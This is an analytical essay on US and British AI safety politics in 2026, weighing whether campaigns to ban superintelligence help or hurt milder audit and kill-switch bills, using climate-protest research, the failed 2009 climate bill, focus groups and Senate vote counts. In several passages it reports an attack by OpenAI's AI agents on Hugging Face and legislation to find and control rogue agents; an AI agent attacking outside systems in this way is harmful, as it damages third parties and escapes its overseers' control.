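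The effect was small. In an early write-up of the survey, Social Change Lab reports that the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the protests may explain only part of that. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which predicts a gain in support of about 0.02 points, but average support rose by 0.06. A UN climate summit was taking place at the same time, and the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests.

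The same survey found no sign that the protests increased support for climate policies, which matters more to anyone trying to pass a law than the popularity of Friends of the Earth. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became, if anything, slightly less supportive of those policies, though this could easily have been chance.

Other studies have mixed results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which such protests hurt the activists' image but not support for climate action. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments with 485 and 455 people. In one, a radical wing made the moderates more popular, and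 in the other it only made the radicals less popular. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results from showing British adults real news articles about disruptive protests.

Most AI prohibition groups, including MIRI and ControlAI, combine a drastic demand with peaceful methods. In the experiments, that combination neither helped nor harmed the moderates much. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics that produced a contrast, but few people have heard of them. By comparison, more than 90% of people in the British survey said they knew of Just Stop Oil. Violence would be much riskier. Waging Nonviolence, which generally favors disruptive protest, says there is some evidence that violence against people damages support for a cause.

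Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Just Stop Oil study, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI safety groups could learn from the range of strategies in the climate movement. That seems reasonable, but the evidence is about public opinion of activist groups. A senator deciding whether to support an audit rule knows more about the alternatives and faces other pressures.

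### The climate bill that failed in 2010

The American climate bill of 2009, known as Waxman-Markey, is a closer parallel, because it came from a compromise between companies and large environmental groups that others in the movement called too weak. They negotiated through the US Climate Action Partnership, whose members included General Electric, Duke Energy and the Environmental Defense Fund. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, most of which they would at first have received free. Greenpeace opposed it, as did Representative Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat who thought it would not solve the problem.

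The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. The Senate never voted on a version of its own, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010.

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, gave the best-known explanation of the bill's failure in a 2013 report, *Naming the Problem*. She argued that the bill's backers had relied on bargains among insiders and never built a movement that could put pressure on legislators in their home states. Republican voters and activists had meanwhile turned sharply against climate policy, so corporate support no longer brought Republican votes. She contrasted this with the 2010 health care reform, whose supporters had organized across the country. Many had campaigned for a public insurance plan that Congress left out of the final law. Skocpol wanted future climate bills to return the money from permits to citizens, to give ordinary people a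 reason to defend the law.

Critics such as the climate writer Joe Romm thought she let President Obama off too lightly for failing to fight for the bill. Others blamed the bill's failure on the recession, the fossil fuel industry's spending and the Senate's 60-vote rule. Health reform also had an advantage unrelated to organizing, since all 60 members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for it in December 2009. Senators from coal and manufacturing states made such unity much harder to achieve on climate.

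Forty-four House Democrats voted against the climate bill, mostly because they thought it went too far, and in the Senate it lacked votes from the center and right. Its failure therefore doesn't show that radical critics defeat moderate bills. It also doesn't show that a stronger movement would have saved the bill, since there is no way to test that. It does suggest that a bargain between companies and advocacy groups is not enough if voters don't care about the result, so an AI bill in 2027 could fail even if Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

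### What research on AI messages has found

*Go Mobilize*, published in 2023, found no significant research on whether protests about AI are effective, so it drew lessons from protests against genetically modified food. Researchers have since tested how people respond to warnings about AI, but none of the available studies tests whether hearing a demand for a ban changes support for a milder rule.

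The most useful evidence comes from focus groups that a polling firm held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to rate each message as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that they supported six proposals, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

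Persuading people that a catastrophe was plausible was harder. In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm says the change had a sizable persuasive effect, but it also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds and doesn't report how many people took part.

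Advocates of modest rules may not need to persuade voters that AI could kill everyone, since participants backed the rules anyway. Talk of catastrophe did not put people off when it came with a real example. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits America set for itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is closer to what prohibition advocates want than to anything in the main House bills.

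Two smaller studies show that people can change their minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

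In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes with material on AI's catastrophic risks. Afterward, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. People often give the answer they think a researcher wants, especially when asked directly whether they have changed their minds, so this figure is probably too high.

Researchers could easily design a better experiment by asking people, or legislative staff, about a bill like the FRONTIER Act after showing some of them a call for a ban, some a call for audits and some nothing about AI policy. Comparing the groups' answers would show whether the demand for a ban makes the bill look more reasonable or more suspect.

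### The order of events in 2026

No one has run that experiment, so the main evidence is what happened in 2026. The order of events can rule out some causes, but it cannot prove that one event caused another.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | House members release the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, and Amodei calls for a government power to block dangerous models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
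| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic and accuses AI companies of gambling with people's lives |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
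| 19 November | Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stronger laws |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it six weeks before Sanders and Casar announced the ban bill, so the ban bill cannot have prompted it. Coxon's resignation cannot have prompted the decision to propose a ban, because Coxon resigned five days after that decision. The cause of Trahan's revision is much harder to identify, because the revision followed the attack, the resignation, the ban bill, an election and months of complaints about preemption.

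### Did ControlAI change legislators' positions?

If prohibition advocates have persuaded any legislators directly, the clearest evidence should come from ControlAI, which publishes its numbers. Its *Superintelligent AI* says the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and that more than 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada support its campaign.

lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, gives more detail. The British total reached 125 in May 2026 after 16 months of work by about three full-time advisers who began without any political contacts. About half the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed its statement after a meeting. The article's writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose this as a potential conflict of interest.

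One comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns places it at or near the top for speed. The comparison is difficult because the campaigns asked for different things. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year, while ControlAI signed up roughly 46 in 16 months. But the People's Pledge started with a wealthy chairman and majority public support, while few British politicians had ever discussed superintelligence.

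The statement signed by 125 politicians says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it asks Britain only to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A legislator could sign it and still oppose a ban, so the number of signatures measures support for binding regulation, which many reform critics also want.

ControlAI's most concrete result in Parliament is modest too. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data center in an emergency. The House had not considered it by early May. ControlAI wants a ban, but here it helped write the kind of rule that moderates want, which helps them more directly than making them look reasonable. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent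 AI* that by September there were bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States, though their existence does not show that either could pass.

The evidence is weaker for the United States. Over about nine months, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices, with little more than one full-time employee. Its supporters have sent over 195,000 messages to elected officials. The group doesn't publish a count of members of Congress who support its position, and nothing in the public record shows that a briefing led to the Sanders and Casar bill.

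Sanders seems to have taken up the issue for a different reason. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, he first called for a halt to building AI data centers so that the technology would benefit everyone and not only the richest 1%. ControlAI says it does not support data center moratoriums because they do not address the risk of extinction. It could still have influenced Sanders later, but his campaign against the AI industry did not begin with ControlAI's argument.

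ControlAI could test its own influence, because it knows which congressional offices it briefed and when. If those offices were quicker than similar ones to back strong bills after the Hugging Face attack, that would suggest the briefings had prepared them to act. But members who accept a briefing on extinction may already be worried about it, and the comparison would have to account for that.

### Did pressure for a ban move the companies?

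A company that fears a ban has a reason to support milder rules, and some of the dates fit that theory. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September asking them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The email came six days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill and one day after Coxon resigned. Amodei's essay followed three days later.

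But both companies had published plans for mandatory federal rules in June, before any member of Congress had announced a ban bill. Amodei said he was slowing down because of AI's own progress and the Hugging Face attack, though a chief executive might not admit to giving in to activists. Still, in July more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for the tools to pace development. Pressure from employees, whom the companies need and cannot easily replace, is at least as plausible a cause as a bill with little chance of passing.

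Internal messages in which executives discussed the ban bill would be stronger evidence, as would a company's offer of concessions in exchange for help defeating it, but neither is public. Amodei has also continued to argue against a pause, so if radical pressure did change his position, it did so only partly.

### Did the demand for a ban hurt milder bills?

Opponents of regulation talk as if every proposal would halt AI development. In mid-September, the leading House bills called for audits and emergency shutdown powers. House Speaker Mike Johnson nonetheless told reporters that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

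It is much harder to show that this lost the moderate bills any votes. Republican leaders tried to block state AI laws in 2025, long before Sanders and Casar proposed a ban, so their opposition does not depend on that proposal. The warnings that Johnson and Trump dismissed came largely from the industry, so opponents could have quoted Amodei and Coxon even if every activist had stayed silent. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

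The ban has divided Democrats. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes a split between Sanders and colleagues who favor narrower steps, such as tougher safety reviews. But the disagreement that has reduced support for a bill is over preemption. Roll Call reported that the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law had made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Reform critics, rather than prohibition advocates, made most of the case against preemption.

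Their objections appear to have strengthened the bill. Its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July, much as Bullock had asked, and Trahan's November outline goes further. This is better evidence of influence than the prohibition groups have, because the critics published specific requests and the sponsors then made similar changes. But the changes could also lose Obernolte's support, and a bill without Republican votes can't get past the Senate's rules or a veto.

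Some radicals and moderates do cooperate. On 15 September, Trahan spoke at a Washington event that also featured Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and said her bill should "just be the start". An advocate of a ban could support the bill as a first step, but opponents of regulation fear that a modest law will lead to a much stricter one.

### Incidents, insiders and public opinion

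The attack on Hugging Face is the event most likely to have changed minds in Congress. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it as a reason for their Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents. Senator Hawley opened an investigation into the attack.

Coxon's resignation has nearly as strong a claim. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced that week's alarm in Congress to warnings from Anthropic insiders. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers were promoting new proposals. It quoted Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, as saying, "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher."

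Some politicians cited the chief executives instead. Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* reports House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries as saying that Congress should act to slow AI down, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro called the companies' statements a flashing red light.

This doesn't make the activists irrelevant. Coxon's warning was as blunt as anything from MIRI, so the reaction to it supports Nate Soares's view that politicians will listen to plain talk about extinction. The reaction also suggests that the messenger matters. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and had just given up a job there, which made the warning hard to dismiss as ignorant or self-serving. Years of campaigning may also have prepared legislators to take it seriously, though no evidence yet separates that effect from the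 shock of the events.

Public opinion cannot easily explain the timing, because the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll had already found very little support for unregulated development. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites more recent figures without naming the pollsters. Four in five Americans, including nearly 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Two-thirds think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly.

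Such views probably made it safe for legislators to respond once something drew their attention. They also complicate the idea of a radical flank. Most Americans in the institute's poll wanted superintelligence held back, so a demand that looks extreme in Congress may look ordinary to voters. If so, it would do little to make audits seem moderate by comparison.

### What the new Congress could pass

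Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January 2027. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against Republicans, though this is not a survey result. Many voters also rejected data centers in local ballots, but Tom's Hardware notes that they were worried about electricity bills and noise as well as AI. The election was therefore not a clear vote for any particular safety law, let alone a halt.

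The table shows how many Republicans a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 250 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 250 | 40 |

In the first House vote, Democrats can lose 32 of their own members and still pass a bill. In every other vote, each Democrat who rejects the bill as too weak raises the number of Republicans it needs by one. If six Democratic senators voted no, the bill would need 10 Republicans to end a filibuster and 17 to override a veto. So advocates of stronger rules will have bargaining power in the House, but using it could make a bill harder to pass in the Senate.

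A ban has no apparent way to pass with these numbers. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda, and the ban bill's supporters can introduce it again in January. But The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that Trump's executive order on AI rules out even mandatory licensing before a model's release. Since Trump rejects licensing, he would surely veto a ban.

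The veto also weakens the usual argument for having a radical wing, which is that the threat of a stronger law makes opponents accept a weaker one. Trump has little reason to sign an audit law to avoid a superintelligence ban when he can veto both. The threat might be more effective in California or in the next presidential race. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives want the ban to be a priority for Democratic candidates, and that Sanders said they "have got to start talking about it now".

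Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes for an AI bill are probably achievable, because Republicans such as Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have led efforts to act. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) also expects Democrats might get some Republican help. But Wiblin doubts that Congress could override a veto at today's level of concern without making the rules too weak to be of much use.

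He suggests starting with measures that might attract 70 or more senators, such as tightening controls on chip exports and making companies protect their models from Chinese theft before they train stronger ones. Whistleblower protection, incident reports and kill switches might also win large majorities, though he is less sure of those. Congress could fund CAISI through a defense bill that a president would find hard to veto. Committees could also question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests, which needs no new law.

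Moderates and radicals could work together on most of this list. Incident reports and hearings would give both evidence, and a halt would require better security and a way to shut models down. They would be most likely to split over preemption. A Republican senator may demand limits on state law in exchange for a vote, and many safety advocates would rather have no bill than one with those limits.

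Wiblin does not think these measures would be enough. He wants a slowdown while models are near human level, but he expects that a veto-proof majority for one would require another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He guesses that the public's slogan would then be "ban superintelligence" and that many of the legislators writing the law would know little about AI, so he wants people to draft good legislation now. Moderates have most of the experience in writing audit rules and defining thresholds, while groups such as MIRI have worked out how to monitor chips and enforce a halt. If neither had a bill ready, Congress might improvise one within days, as officials did with the export order against Fable 5.
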